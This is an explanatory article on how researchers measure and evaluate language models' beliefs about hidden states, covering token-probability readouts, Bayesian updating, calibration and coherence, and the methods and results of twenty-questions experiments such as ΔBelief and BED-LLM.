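# Measuring Whether Language Models Hold Calibrated Beliefs About Hidden States

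## What a belief about a hidden state is, and what calibration asks of it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Companies now use these models in long conversations, where the fact that matters is often one the model cannot observe, such as the secret word in a game of twenty questions, a user's taste in films, or the bias of a coin. That fact is the *hidden state*, and its correct value in a given episode is the *target concept*. A model's *belief* is the probability it gives to some value of the hidden state. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tracked these beliefs turn by turn to see whether they changed as the evidence warranted. Most groups measured belief from the model's token probabilities. This requires access to those probabilities, so nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight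 models, which anyone can download and run, and applies only indirectly to the strongest commercial models.

### Probabilities of tokens and of phrases

The pieces of text are *tokens*: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. The last layers of the network give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question of who directed *Fight Club*. Suppose the network gives "David" a probability of 0.7. Append "David" to the text, run the network again, and suppose "Fincher" now gets 0.9. The probability of the whole name is the product:

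P(David Fincher | question) = P(David | question) × P(Fincher | question, David) = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

This is the chain rule, and it works for a phrase of any length. The product shrinks quickly as the phrase gets longer. Fifty words with probability 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014, and a computer would round the probability of a much longer text to zero. Researchers therefore use the natural logarithm of the probability, the *log-probability*. A phrase's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For the fifty words, it is about −11.2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

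Each of these probabilities depends on the preceding text. To estimate a belief, a researcher therefore adds a short *elicitation prompt* to the conversation so far and measures the probability that the model continues with the target concept. This token readout is one of several possible *readouts*; another is to ask the model for a number. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the token readout in twenty questions and call the change in log-probability from one turn to the next ΔBelief.

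### Bayes' rule and the belief state

Take a box in which half the coins are fair and half land heads three times in four. Someone draws a coin, keeps it out of sight and reports the flips. The hidden state is the type of coin. Before any flip, the probability of "biased" is 0.5 (the *prior*), or odds of 1 to 1. The first flip comes up heads. A biased coin does that with probability 0.75 and a fair one with probability 0.5, so the *likelihood ratio* is 1.5. Bayes' rule in odds form is then one multiplication:

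posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are now 1.5 to 1, which makes the *posterior* probability of "biased" 0.60. A second head raises the odds to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. A tail would then halve the odds (0.25 / 0.5), lowering the probability to 0.53. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so each head adds 0.41 nats to the log odds and each tail subtracts 0.69, whatever the belief was before. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses ratios because nobody can list every hypothesis an open-ended piece of evidence might point to, and in a ratio between two hypotheses the others cancel out.

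The hidden state can also be a quantity. In the coin task from *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), it is the coin's bias, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at the start. The exact posterior mean is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). Seven heads in ten flips give 0.67, which is closer to 0.5 than the raw frequency of 0.70 because the prior still has a small effect.

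Decision theorists have long used this kind of distribution. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. Because the robot cannot observe where it is, it keeps a *belief state*, a probability for every place it might be. It needs more than the single most probable place, because only the spread of the distribution shows when it is lost and should stop to read a sign.

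Their small example has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The robot starts on one of the other three, each with probability 1/3. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays put. After this move, the four squares have probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot then doesn't see the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 0.74.

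A properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic. Once the robot has it, further details of its past moves and observations would add nothing about where it is now, and so could not raise its expected reward. Imran and colleagues credit the link between Bayesian updating and optimal control to work by Åström in 1965. To get this benefit, the robot needs the right map and the right error rates for its sensors. It also needs a good policy, since a robot with a perfect belief can still choose a poor action. Unlike the robot, a language model usually still has the whole transcript in its input, so it doesn't need to carry a summary forward. The theory provides a standard for what a good questioner would extract from that transcript.

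### Four claims about a belief that moves

If a language model is the observer and its belief in "biased" rises after two heads, someone who calls this good updating could mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that the belief moved in the right direction. A stronger claim is that it moved by the right amount, to 0.69 rather than 0.55 or 0.95. *Bayesian coherence* requires only that the model's belief fit its other probabilities. If the model is asked separately for the probability of heads with each type of coin, its odds that the coin is biased should change by the ratio of those two numbers, whether or not they are accurate. *Calibration* usually means that, over many episodes in which the model gives a 0.7 probability that the coin is biased, about 70% of the coins are biased. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines it this way, but "calibrated updates" often refers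 to the amount a belief moves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) keeps the criteria separate and describes scoring against outcomes as orthogonal to coherence.

The box of coins shows how far apart they can come:

- A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.55 after two heads has the direction right and the amount wrong. Samanta and colleagues saw this pattern in their coin task, with smaller models staying too close to the middle and larger ones often overshooting.
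- A model that has the bias backwards, and gives the biased coin only a 0.25 chance of heads, should drop to 0.20 after two heads. If it does, it is perfectly coherent and has moved the wrong way.
- A model may land on 0.69 exactly and yet, in a separate query, put the biased coin's chance of heads at 0.9. By its own likelihoods it should have reached 0.76. The amount is right and coherence fails, as could happen if the model had memorised the answer to a textbook problem.
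- A model that ignores every flip and always gives 0.50 is calibrated to outcomes, because half the coins are biased. It has learned nothing from the evidence.
- Suppose the prompt describes the box as half and half when only one coin in ten is biased. A model that updates flawlessly from the stated prior gives 0.69 after two heads, and the coin is biased in 20% of such episodes.

The last two cases show why a good calibration score cannot replace a test of updating, or the reverse. It also matters which claim an experiment can support. Auzina and colleagues say that their training method needs "sufficiently calibrated updates", and they offer two checks. First, the belief in the secret word rises over a game, and rises more steeply in games that end in success. Second, picking whichever of eight candidate questions raises that belief most leads to more wins. Both are evidence that the belief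 follows the answers. But if every change in log-probability were half as large, the belief would still rise, the rise would still correlate with success, and the same questions would be picked. The checks therefore support the direction of the updates but don't establish whether their size is right.

A more basic requirement is that the numbers a model gives at one moment behave like probabilities. Filbry and colleagues illustrate this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. An agent that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative will pay 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out 1. When they put related forecasting questions to three models in separate chats, they could build such bets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of violation. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro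 and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B, so it matters a good deal whether two probabilities come from the same conversation. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compute the largest guaranteed profit against forecasts about stock returns, a measure that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They find that irrelevant details in the prompt can increase it tenfold. A model that fails this test may still act on the numbers it gives. Yamin and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities.

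### Two senses of "world model"

Auzina and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, and the training visibly sped up the belief changes only in the larger one. They suggest that the method suits "models with more calibrated internal world models". An "internal world model" can simply mean a distribution over hidden states, conditioned on the history of the conversation, which is the same thing as the robot's belief state. Their measurements apply only to this modest meaning.

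Other researchers use "world model" to mean a mechanism inside the network that represents how the world is or works. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to define this precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activity, such as a linear one, gives the robot's position on a floor plan. It uses that model if the position is enough to determine the commands. To exclude trivial cases, the definition also requires that the same kind of simple function can't get the position from the raw images. Good behaviour doesn't prove that a system has a world model, since a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, and few people would say that it has a model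 of the game. The definition covers only the current state, whereas planning researchers usually want a model to include the effects of actions too, and some cognitive scientists want a causal model.

Researchers disagree about whether language models hold beliefs about hidden states. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes two opposing views. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the models learn a compressed and usable representation of the world, while the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes much of their success to "approximate retrieval" from stored training data. Belief curves cannot settle the disagreement, because a lookup table could in principle produce a perfect one. A model's activations provide more direct evidence.

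### Whether token probabilities are beliefs

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*, and Keeling and Street take credences to be mental states that help explain behaviour. They think it is plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They object more sharply to measuring credences with token probabilities, because these are probabilities of strings, while a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Using one to measure the other therefore requires a way to connect them.

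Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a way to derive a model's credence in p from its output probabilities. The model is asked "Is it the case that p?", and its credence is the total probability of all the ways of assenting, divided by the total for assenting and dissenting together. Keeling and Street reject essentially this formula because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p, and because two wordings of the same question can give different values. Hofweber and colleagues have an answer to the first objection, since they exclude hedged replies on purpose, as comments on the model's own epistemic state. The second objection seems hard to dismiss by reasoning alone, and experiments can measure how much the wording matters.

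Wagner and Abend raise a different objection. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text reproduces how people write about coins, including their lean towards "heads". A model that maximizes correct guesses should put all of its probability on heads, because heads is the more likely outcome. Neither probability is 0.6, and Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should state the probability in its answer. Their argument bears on the overshooting in the coin task, where Samanta and colleagues used the model's probability of "heads" for the next flip as its estimate of the bias. A model that inferred the bias accurately but maximized correct guesses would look overconfident by that measure.

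*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless (2025)* raises a broader doubt. It argues that training is token prediction from start to finish, so any implicit beliefs would be about correlations between tokens. Hofweber and colleagues accept a related argument for *base models*, which are trained only to predict text. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state of a base model does its job if it helps to match the training text, true or not. They think later training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. On their account, the base models that Imran and colleagues tested may have no beliefs to update, however coherently their probabilities change.

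The best recent case in favour is behavioural. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 questions and decisions about the same uncertain fact, for 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They tested whether one number inferred for each case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out responses. For highly capable models, it ranked those responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. Smolin and Wilder take no side on whether this amounts to real belief, and they used written answers, so the result supports talking about models' beliefs more than it supports the token readout.

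A thinner notion of belief is enough for measurement. *BASIL (2025)*, a study of sycophancy, uses "beliefs" to mean elicited probability estimates and assumes nothing about internal states behind them. This usage makes no claim about consciousness and ties each belief to the readout that produced it. However, the estimate may not predict anything else the model does. In Smolin and Wilder's data, the link between estimates and other behavior was weakest in the less capable models, and the twenty questions experiments trained models of only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

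## Reading a belief from token probabilities

Small choices in the readout determine what a belief measurement can show. The simplest readout tracks the log-probability of the target concept. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* used this method for twenty questions in 2025, and Auzina and colleagues developed it into ΔBelief.

### The procedure, turn by turn

In their version of the game, one of the two small models, both from the Qwen3 family, asks the questions. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, knows the secret word and answers them. To measure the questioner's belief after turn t, a researcher who also knows the secret takes these steps:

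1. Freeze the conversation at the end of turn t, with the instructions and all the questions and answers so far.
2. Append the elicitation prompt. In twenty questions this is "Is the secret", followed by the target concept.
3. Run the network once over the whole text and add up the log-probabilities of the target concept's tokens. The sum is log b_t.
4. Delete the added text and let the game go on, so that the prompt never becomes part of the conversation.
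5. Do the same after the next turn, and subtract.

In symbols:

b_t = p(target | history up to turn t, elicitation prompt)

ΔBelief_t = log b_t − log b_(t−1)

Suppose the secret is "honeycrisp", which is three tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is 0.016, a log-probability of −4.12. If the next answer raises the first token's probability to 0.06 and leaves the others unchanged, the log-probability becomes −3.02. ΔBelief is then 1.10, the logarithm of 3.

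The model writes nothing during the measurement, so there is no sampling noise, and each belief takes one pass through the network. The method also works on games that the model didn't play. The main restriction is that somebody must know the right answer, which is easy to arrange in research and training but not in a live conversation with a user whose tastes nobody has written down.

The paper's indices need checking before anyone repeats the measurement. In its notation, the history at step t ends with the answer to question t − 1, so a literal reading attributes each change in belief to the question after the one that caused it. The method makes sense only if b_t is the belief after the answer to question t, so the formulas above use that convention.

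### What an ideal reasoner would show

Bayes' rule fixes how far the number should move. After an answer, an ideal reasoner's belief in the target concept is

new belief = old belief × p(answer | target) / p(answer)

Here p(answer) is the probability that the reasoner gave to that answer before hearing it, averaged over all the candidates. If the answerer is truthful and every question has a definite answer, p(answer | target) is 1. Taking logarithms then leaves

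ΔBelief = −log p(answer)

So the change depends only on how surprising the answer was. It is never negative, because no probability exceeds 1, and it is zero when the reasoner fully expected the answer.

For a yes/no question where "yes" has probability p, the average change is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This peaks at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when p is one half. The average runs over all the secrets the reasoner considers possible, each weighted by its probability, so a single lucky answer can exceed the bound. With 16 equally likely words, three questions of different breadth would give these changes:

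| Words for which the answer is "yes" | ΔBelief after "yes" | ΔBelief after "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 of 16 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 1 of 16 | 2.77 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Four even splits identify the word, and their four changes of 0.69 add up to 2.77, which is ln 16. A player who names the right word straight away also gains 2.77. The totals must be equal because the ΔBeliefs of a game add up to the last log-probability minus the first. So once a game has ended in certainty, only the number of turns, not the sum, gives information about the quality of the questions.

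Auzina and colleagues' game allows slightly more than 0.69 nats. Their answerer replies "Finished" as soon as a question mentions the secret, even in passing. A question such as "Is it a fruit, such as an apple, a banana or a grape?" therefore has three possible outcomes, and the bound on the average rises to ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The trained models learned to ask questions like this, which name a category and its best-known members.

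### Why the raw values are so large

Auzina and colleagues report raw ΔBelief values from about −22 to 24, far beyond either bound. A rise of 24 nats multiplies a probability by about 26 billion. The researchers started from the 10,000 most common English nouns and told the questioner that the secret is a frequent noun. If all 10,000 were equally likely, finding the secret would raise its log-probability by 9.2 nats over the entire game. A fall of 22 nats is even stranger, because an ideal reasoner who hears only truthful answers never lowers its probability for the secret.

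The paper gives the range while explaining how to scale the training reward. The range has at least four plausible causes, and nobody has reported how much each contributes.

The answerer makes mistakes. Two of the published sample games have "honeycrisp" as the secret. In one, the answerer agrees that it is a red apple "like a Granny Smith or a Fuji"; in the other, it denies that it is a red apple such as a Granny Smith, Gala or Red Delicious. In a related game about cities, where the secret was Ujjain, the answerer denied that the city was in India, then placed it in central India in its next answer. Belief in the target should fall after a wrong answer. If a reasoner expects 5% of answers to be wrong and asks a question that splits the candidates evenly, a correct answer adds 0.64 nats to the target's log-probability and a wrong one subtracts 2.30, which is still far from −22. For one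 wrong answer to lower an ideal reasoner's log-probability by 22 nats, the reasoner would have to expect fewer than one error in 3.6 billion answers.

The conversation may also contain the target, or part of it. Shortly before the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model reached "honeycrisp", it asked about apples associated with "crisp". Language models readily repeat text from their input, so the presence of those letters could raise the target's probability whether the answer was yes or no. Under the rules, a question that contains the whole word ends the game, but the answerer is also a language model and may not notice the word. If the researcher takes another reading after the final question, the copying effect would be strongest there.

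A model's usual phrasing also affects the probability it gives each candidate. The elicitation prompt begins "Is the secret", and in the sample game the 1.7-billion-parameter model's questions begin "Is the secret word". After the prompt, the most probable next token may well be "word", with very little probability left for any candidate. The 4-billion-parameter model's phrasing changes from "Is the object" to "Is the plant" to "Is the fruit". Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the effect of phrasing that stays constant, but the effect of a change during the game remains in ΔBelief and looks like evidence.

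Finally, logarithms magnify changes among tiny probabilities. Raising a word's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million adds 13.8 nats, even though the model is still practically certain not to name it, while raising it from one half to one adds only 0.69. One remedy is to set a floor, as Filbry and colleagues do when they raise every probability below one in a million to that value before comparing a model's distribution with an exact one. In twenty questions, the same floor would keep every ΔBelief between −13.8 and 13.8.

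### Believing and being ready to guess

Even a moderate ΔBelief can arise in two ways. The model may raise the target's probability relative to the other candidates, or it may give more probability to the candidates as a whole. Suppose 16 candidates remain. After the elicitation prompt, the model gives the target a probability of 0.02 and all 16 together 0.16. The remaining 0.84 goes to continuations that name no candidate, such as "word a kind of fruit". After the next answer, the target has 0.06 and the 16 together have 0.48, so the target's share of the candidates' total is still one eighth.

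ΔBelief is ln(0.06 / 0.02) = 1.10, which looks like a very informative answer. Yet the target's share of the candidates was 0.02 / 0.16 = 0.125 before and is 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125 after. The model has become three times as ready to name something and has learned nothing about which word to name. The log-probability splits exactly into these two parts:

log b = log(total probability of all candidates) + log(target's share of that total)

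The error can run in the other direction. Suppose the target stays at 0.02 while the total falls from 0.16 to 0.04. ΔBelief is zero, but the target's share of the total has risen from one in eight to one in two, a gain of 1.39 nats.

In twenty questions, readiness to guess probably grows over time, because players ask about categories first and name things later. A model trained on many such games would put more probability on names at turn 15 than at turn 2, even if the answers in between were useless. Auzina and colleagues' plain-language summary for ICML 2026 describes the quantity as "an internal hunch about the right answer". That description fits the target's share better than the raw probability.

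How much this matters depends on the comparison. When a curve rises from turn to turn, much of the rise can come from a growing readiness to guess. Comparing several questions at the same point in the same game is safer because the turn number is the same, though a question worded as a guess could still make further guesses more likely. Reporting the two parts separately would show how large the effect is in a given experiment, and it requires little extra computation when the candidate list is of moderate size.

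### Word length, word endings and synonyms

The token readout measures the probability of a string, so it depends partly on how the word is spelled. The penalty for longer words is often small, because the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. In the "honeycrisp" example, the two extra tokens lowered the probability only from 0.02 to 0.016.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, a common correction, would do more harm than good here. It would raise the log-probability of "honeycrisp" from −4.12 to −1.37, far above the −3.91 of a one-token word with a probability of 0.02. The corrected values would no longer correspond to a probability distribution over words. The correction would also shrink the evidence for longer words. An answer that doubled the probability of both words would add 0.69 nats to the short word's score but only 0.23 to the long one's.

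Auzina and colleagues plot a "normalized" log-probability of the target against the number of turns, but they don't define "normalized". It could mean dividing by the number of tokens, subtracting the starting value, or rescaling to a fixed range. Elsewhere in the paper, "normalization" refers to adjustments to the reward during training, such as discarding negative values, which doesn't explain the plots. Whichever meaning is right, the curves can show which model's belief rises sooner or more steeply, but without a definition, readers can't compare the curves' height with the 0.69 nats that an ideal reasoner would average.

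A smaller problem is that the elicitation prompt stops at the target, without a question mark. The probability of "apple" includes every continuation that starts with "apple", such as "apple tree" and "apple pie", and the probability of "honey" may include "honeycrisp". The effect is mild for a single target, but a researcher who adds up the probabilities of a list of candidates will count some probability twice. Including the closing question mark in the measured string removes the problem.

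Synonyms limit how high the measured probability of the secret can go. A model may be certain that the secret is a piece of furniture for several people to sit on and still divide its probability between "sofa" and "couch". If "sofa" gets 0.4, its log-probability can't go above −0.92, however good the evidence. The answerer accepts a "semantically equivalent variation" of the secret, such as "laugh" for "laughter", so a model can win with a form that the belief measurement ignores. Adding up the probabilities of all accepted forms would make the measurement consistent with the rules of the game.

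Holtzman and colleagues described the general problem in 2021 and called it surface form competition. In their example, a model has to choose what a person could use to get completely under water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which isn't among the options, takes much of the probability. They proposed dividing each option's probability by the probability of the same words after a neutral prompt from the same domain, which removes the advantage that common words have regardless of the question.

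ΔBelief includes a correction of the same form. Summed from the start of the game, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability after the conversation to its probability before. If a rare spelling always lowers the target's probability by a factor of ten, that factor appears in both probabilities and cancels. Word frequency, length and synonyms therefore distort the level of b_t much more than they distort its changes. The factor doesn't cancel when the conversation changes which form the model prefers, as it would if the answerer, or the model in an earlier question, had used the word "couch".

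### Other readouts

Several other procedures avoid some of these problems, at the price of more computation or stronger assumptions. For 16 candidates, the requirements compare as follows:

| Readout | Work for one reading | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the target | one pass | token probabilities |
| Probability renormalised over candidates | 16 short endings after one shared history | token probabilities |
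| Yes/no compatibility | 16 short questions | text, or better the probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| Multiple choice with rotated options | 16 questions, each with 16 options | probabilities of the option letters |
| Sampled and filtered candidates | a batch of samples, plus a check of each new candidate against every past answer | text, or better the probabilities of the answers |
| Stated probabilities | one written reply | text |

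**Renormalising over candidates** means scoring every candidate after the same prompt and dividing each probability by their sum. This gives the target's share and cancels any general tendency to guess that raises all candidates in the same proportion. Preferences for particular words remain, so "sofa" and "settee" would still get different shares on the same evidence. The researcher also has to supply the list of candidates. In the twenty questions experiments, the final list had 4,678 words, and scoring them all is manageable because they share the same history. The questioner never saw that list, so renormalising over it measures what the model would believe if it knew that the secret was one of those words. The model may have been considering others.

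**Compatibility questions** use the model's judgment about an animal instead of the probability of its name. Filbry and colleagues take a changing list of animals, have the model assess how compatible each one is with all the answers so far, and divide each result by the total. Rare names are no longer at a disadvantage, because the model doesn't have to produce them. The procedure also assumes that all the animals are equally likely before the first question, since each is perfectly compatible with an empty history. That assumption suits a game with randomly drawn secrets but is a poor fit for medical diagnosis, where some conditions are a thousand times more common than others.

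Small errors in the judgments add up over a long list. Suppose the model gives each compatible word a score of 0.9 and each incompatible word 0.1. If 4 of 16 words are compatible, each of the 4 ends up with a probability of 0.19, close to the correct 0.25. If 4 of 1,000 are compatible, the 996 incompatible words have a total score of 99.6, compared with 3.6 for the compatible ones, and each compatible word ends up with a probability below 0.01. A researcher could mistake this for a failure to learn from the answers, but the main cause is that the score of 0.1 should have been much closer to zero.

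**Multiple choice** reduces each candidate to a single letter, so length and synonyms no longer matter, and the model can't avoid guessing. However, models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Samanta and colleagues deal with this by asking the same question once for every option, moving each option along one place each time. With four types of film viewer, they ask four times, and each type appears once under each letter. If the letter A gets a bonus of 0.5 nats whatever it stands for, every type receives that bonus once, so it cancels when each type's four log-probabilities are averaged and the averages are compared. A bias that depends on both the option's content and its position wouldn't cancel completely.

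Multiple choice is probably the cleanest of the token readouts when there are only a handful of known possibilities. It is less suitable for an open game, because the list of options includes the answer. A model that would never have thought of "honeycrisp" may recognise it as option C. The raw token readout tests whether the model can come up with the word, while multiple choice tests whether it can pick the word out. A model could well improve at one of these during a conversation without improving at the other.

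### Sampling candidates and filtering them

When nobody can write down the list in advance, the model can propose its own. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a question-asking system around this idea. The name stands for Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses the next experiment by how much information it is likely to give. At every turn the system builds a belief in the following way:

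1. Keep the candidates from the previous turn that fit the newest answer.
2. Ask the model for a batch of further candidates, with a prompt that encourages variety, and remove duplicates.
3. For each new candidate and each past question, ask the model how probable the recorded answer would be if that candidate were the secret.
4. Discard any candidate for which one of those probabilities falls below a threshold.
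5. Give all the survivors equal probability.

The system then proposes several questions and asks the one with the highest *expected information gain*. This is the average ΔBelief that an ideal reasoner would expect from the question, extended to answers that may be uncertain even when the secret is known. In an illustrative example with celebrities, the question "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 because its answer is uncertain but would be clear once one knew who the person was. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01 because the answer, though almost as uncertain, would stay uncertain even if one knew the name.

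Choudhury and colleagues added the filter because the model's unfiltered guesses were poor. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they used, regularly proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and it narrowed to a few candidates too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew. Rainforth (2026), in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, gives an example in which the answers so far had established that the person was known for contributions to the arts and not to science. Out of 200 independent samples, 93 were Vincent van Gogh, 44 were Salvador Dalí, 37 were Frida Kahlo, and the rest were split among three other names. That distribution has about as much uncertainty as four equally likely names, even though thousands of artists fit the two answers.

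Choudhury and colleagues measured the filter's contribution by replacing the filtered belief with the model's raw one and keeping the rest of the system. They tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 objects. The success rate fell in all 18 combinations of model and category, by between 15 and 70 percentage points. GPT-4o's success rate on animals dropped from 93% to 25%. In 11 of the 18 combinations, the system with raw beliefs did worse than asking the model directly for its next question. This is strong evidence that raw beliefs are a bad basis for choosing questions, but weaker evidence that they are inaccurate, since a system that searches for the most informative question can amplify small errors in the distribution it starts from.

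A second comparison is between two ways of computing the joint distribution over candidates and answers. A language model can name a candidate and then predict the answer, or predict the answer and then name a candidate. Multiplying the two probabilities would give the same joint distribution in either order if the model were consistent, but it generally isn't. Choudhury and colleagues recommend relying on the model's probabilities for short answers given a candidate, and using the model only to sample the candidates themselves. Reversing the order lowered GPT-4o's success with animals from 93% to 70%. Their reasoning also counts against the raw readout, because b_t is a probability over a huge space of possible words, which is the kind they trust least.

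The filtered list has weaknesses that matter little for choosing a good question but a great deal for tracking a belief turn by turn. Every candidate on the list gets the same probability, even if some are more plausible than others. If the model never proposes the target, the target's probability is zero and ΔBelief is undefined. Adding new candidates also lowers the probability of the existing ones. Suppose the target is one of five candidates, an answer removes two of the others, and the next batch adds nine new names. The target's probability falls from 1/5 to 1/12, a ΔBelief of −0.88, even though the answer was evidence for the target.

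*GuessingGame* (2025) avoids lists of names. Its questioner can ask any question, not just yes/no ones. One of its two measures tracks beliefs over general concepts, using a language model to score each concept's relevance. The other filters candidates using ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Across 858 games, higher information gain by these measures strongly predicted faster solutions. Both measures work from the transcript, so they show how informative the questions were to an outside observer, but not whether the questioner itself took in the answers.

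### Measuring a probability or asking for it

The remaining option is to ask the model to state a probability. This works with any commercial model, and a question about whether the coin is biased is about the proposition itself, so spelling and synonyms don't matter. The disadvantage is that the answers are coarse. People rarely write probabilities like 0.00003, and a model that learned from their writing may answer "less than 1%" for every unlikely word. In an open game of twenty questions, the answers would then miss most of the early changes in the target's probability.

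In 2023, Hu and Levy made the best-known case for direct measurement. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to words and sentences with the models' answers to questions about them. Direct measurement generally gave better results, and the answers agreed with it less when the question's wording was further from plain prediction. They concluded that prompting could not replace probability measurements. They tested knowledge of language, which is closely related to the probabilities a model assigns. A belief about a hidden state is further removed from next-word prediction, and the probability of a word that names the state also depends on whether the text would naturally name it at that point.

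Models have improved since then, and newer evidence, including Smolin and Wilder's result for single stated probabilities, is more favourable to asking models to state their beliefs. Filbry and colleagues found that written reasoning brought the beliefs of recent models much closer to Bayes' rule, both in the game of twenty questions and in a synthetic task with exact answers. They also found that reasoning models that did the whole update themselves succeeded about as often as a BED-LLM-style system, and they suggest that such scaffolding may no longer be necessary. Choudhury and colleagues designed BED-LLM for models from 2024.

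Reasoning also makes the timing of the token readout matter. Auzina and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode switched off, so b_t reflects what a single pass through the network can extract from the transcript. A model that reasons before it answers might go through the earlier clues one by one and reach a very different probability. A researcher could append the elicitation prompt before the reasoning, to measure what the model has available immediately, or after it, to get closer to the belief that guides the model's next question. But if the reasoning has just listed "honeycrisp" among the possibilities, the model may then give the word a high probability partly because it is copying it.

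## What the twenty questions experiments measured

Two studies introduced turn-by-turn belief measurement in twenty questions, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In 2025, *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* reported that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs. In 2026, Auzina and colleagues measured Qwen3 models again and concluded that they "successfully integrate evidence". The two studies seem to be largely the work of the same people. The programme of ICML's *Assessing World Models* workshop lists seven researchers in what appears to be the first paper's entry. Five of them also wrote the second paper, in which they thank the other two for help with "early directions".

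### The game and its words

In Auzina and colleagues' version, the questioner has 20 turns to find the secret word. The answerer, Qwen3-14B, sees the secret word and all earlier questions, reasons in at most two short sentences, and gives one of five replies: "Yes", "No", "Repeated", "Invalid" or "Finished". It replies "Invalid" to gibberish or to several questions at once. It replies "Finished" to any question that mentions the secret word, and the game ends as a win.

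The questioner therefore never has to commit to a single guess. In one published game, the secret was "honeycrisp", and the questioner won by asking whether the fruit was "a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple".

Auzina and colleagues wanted a harder game than earlier researchers had used. By their account, previous work that trained models through live play, including *ArCHer* (2024), used only 157 words and set none aside for testing, so a model could memorize the list. They started with 10,000 nouns and used another language model, Grok 3 mini, to remove unsuitable ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash then played 32 games with each remaining word, and they dropped every word it never guessed, which left 4,678 words.

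A player who knew that list could identify any word with 13 questions if each question split the remaining words evenly, so twenty turns are enough in principle. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with about 670 billion parameters, won 14% of its games on the test words. The questioner doesn't see the list, and questions that split the words evenly are hard to find. The filter also favours words that a language model can identify by asking yes/no questions, so beliefs probably rise more on this list than they would for arbitrary nouns.

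The paper's main text lists 198 words for validation and 433 for testing, but its appendix lists 238 and 487. One measure is the share of test words that a model finds in at least one of eight games, so each value should be a whole number of words divided by the size of the test set. Seven of the ten nonzero values fit 433 words (DeepSeek's 47.34% is 205 of 433), one fits 487, and two fit neither. The discrepancy is too small to change any conclusion, but anyone repeating the experiment will need to know which split to use.

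### What the 2025 study found

In the workshop study, the Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for question quality. This control matters because a model that asks poor questions gets little evidence, so its belief should stay nearly flat. The researchers also found, and confirmed with counterfactual experiments, that fine-tuning taught "student models" to make coherent updates they could not make before. The abstract doesn't give numbers or model sizes or describe the counterfactuals, so it is hard to tell how badly the original models did.

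The natural counterfactual test in this game is to change an answer and measure the model's belief again. For a reasoner who expects 5% of answers to be wrong, reversing the true answer to a question that splits the candidates evenly lowers the target's log-probability by 2.94 nats. The reversal would make no difference to a model that only becomes more willing to name things as the game goes on. Because the two transcripts differ by a single word, the comparison also removes most of the effects of phrasing and copying. If the researchers ran a test like this, their evidence that the model updates after fine-tuning is stronger than any rise in the target's probability over the game.

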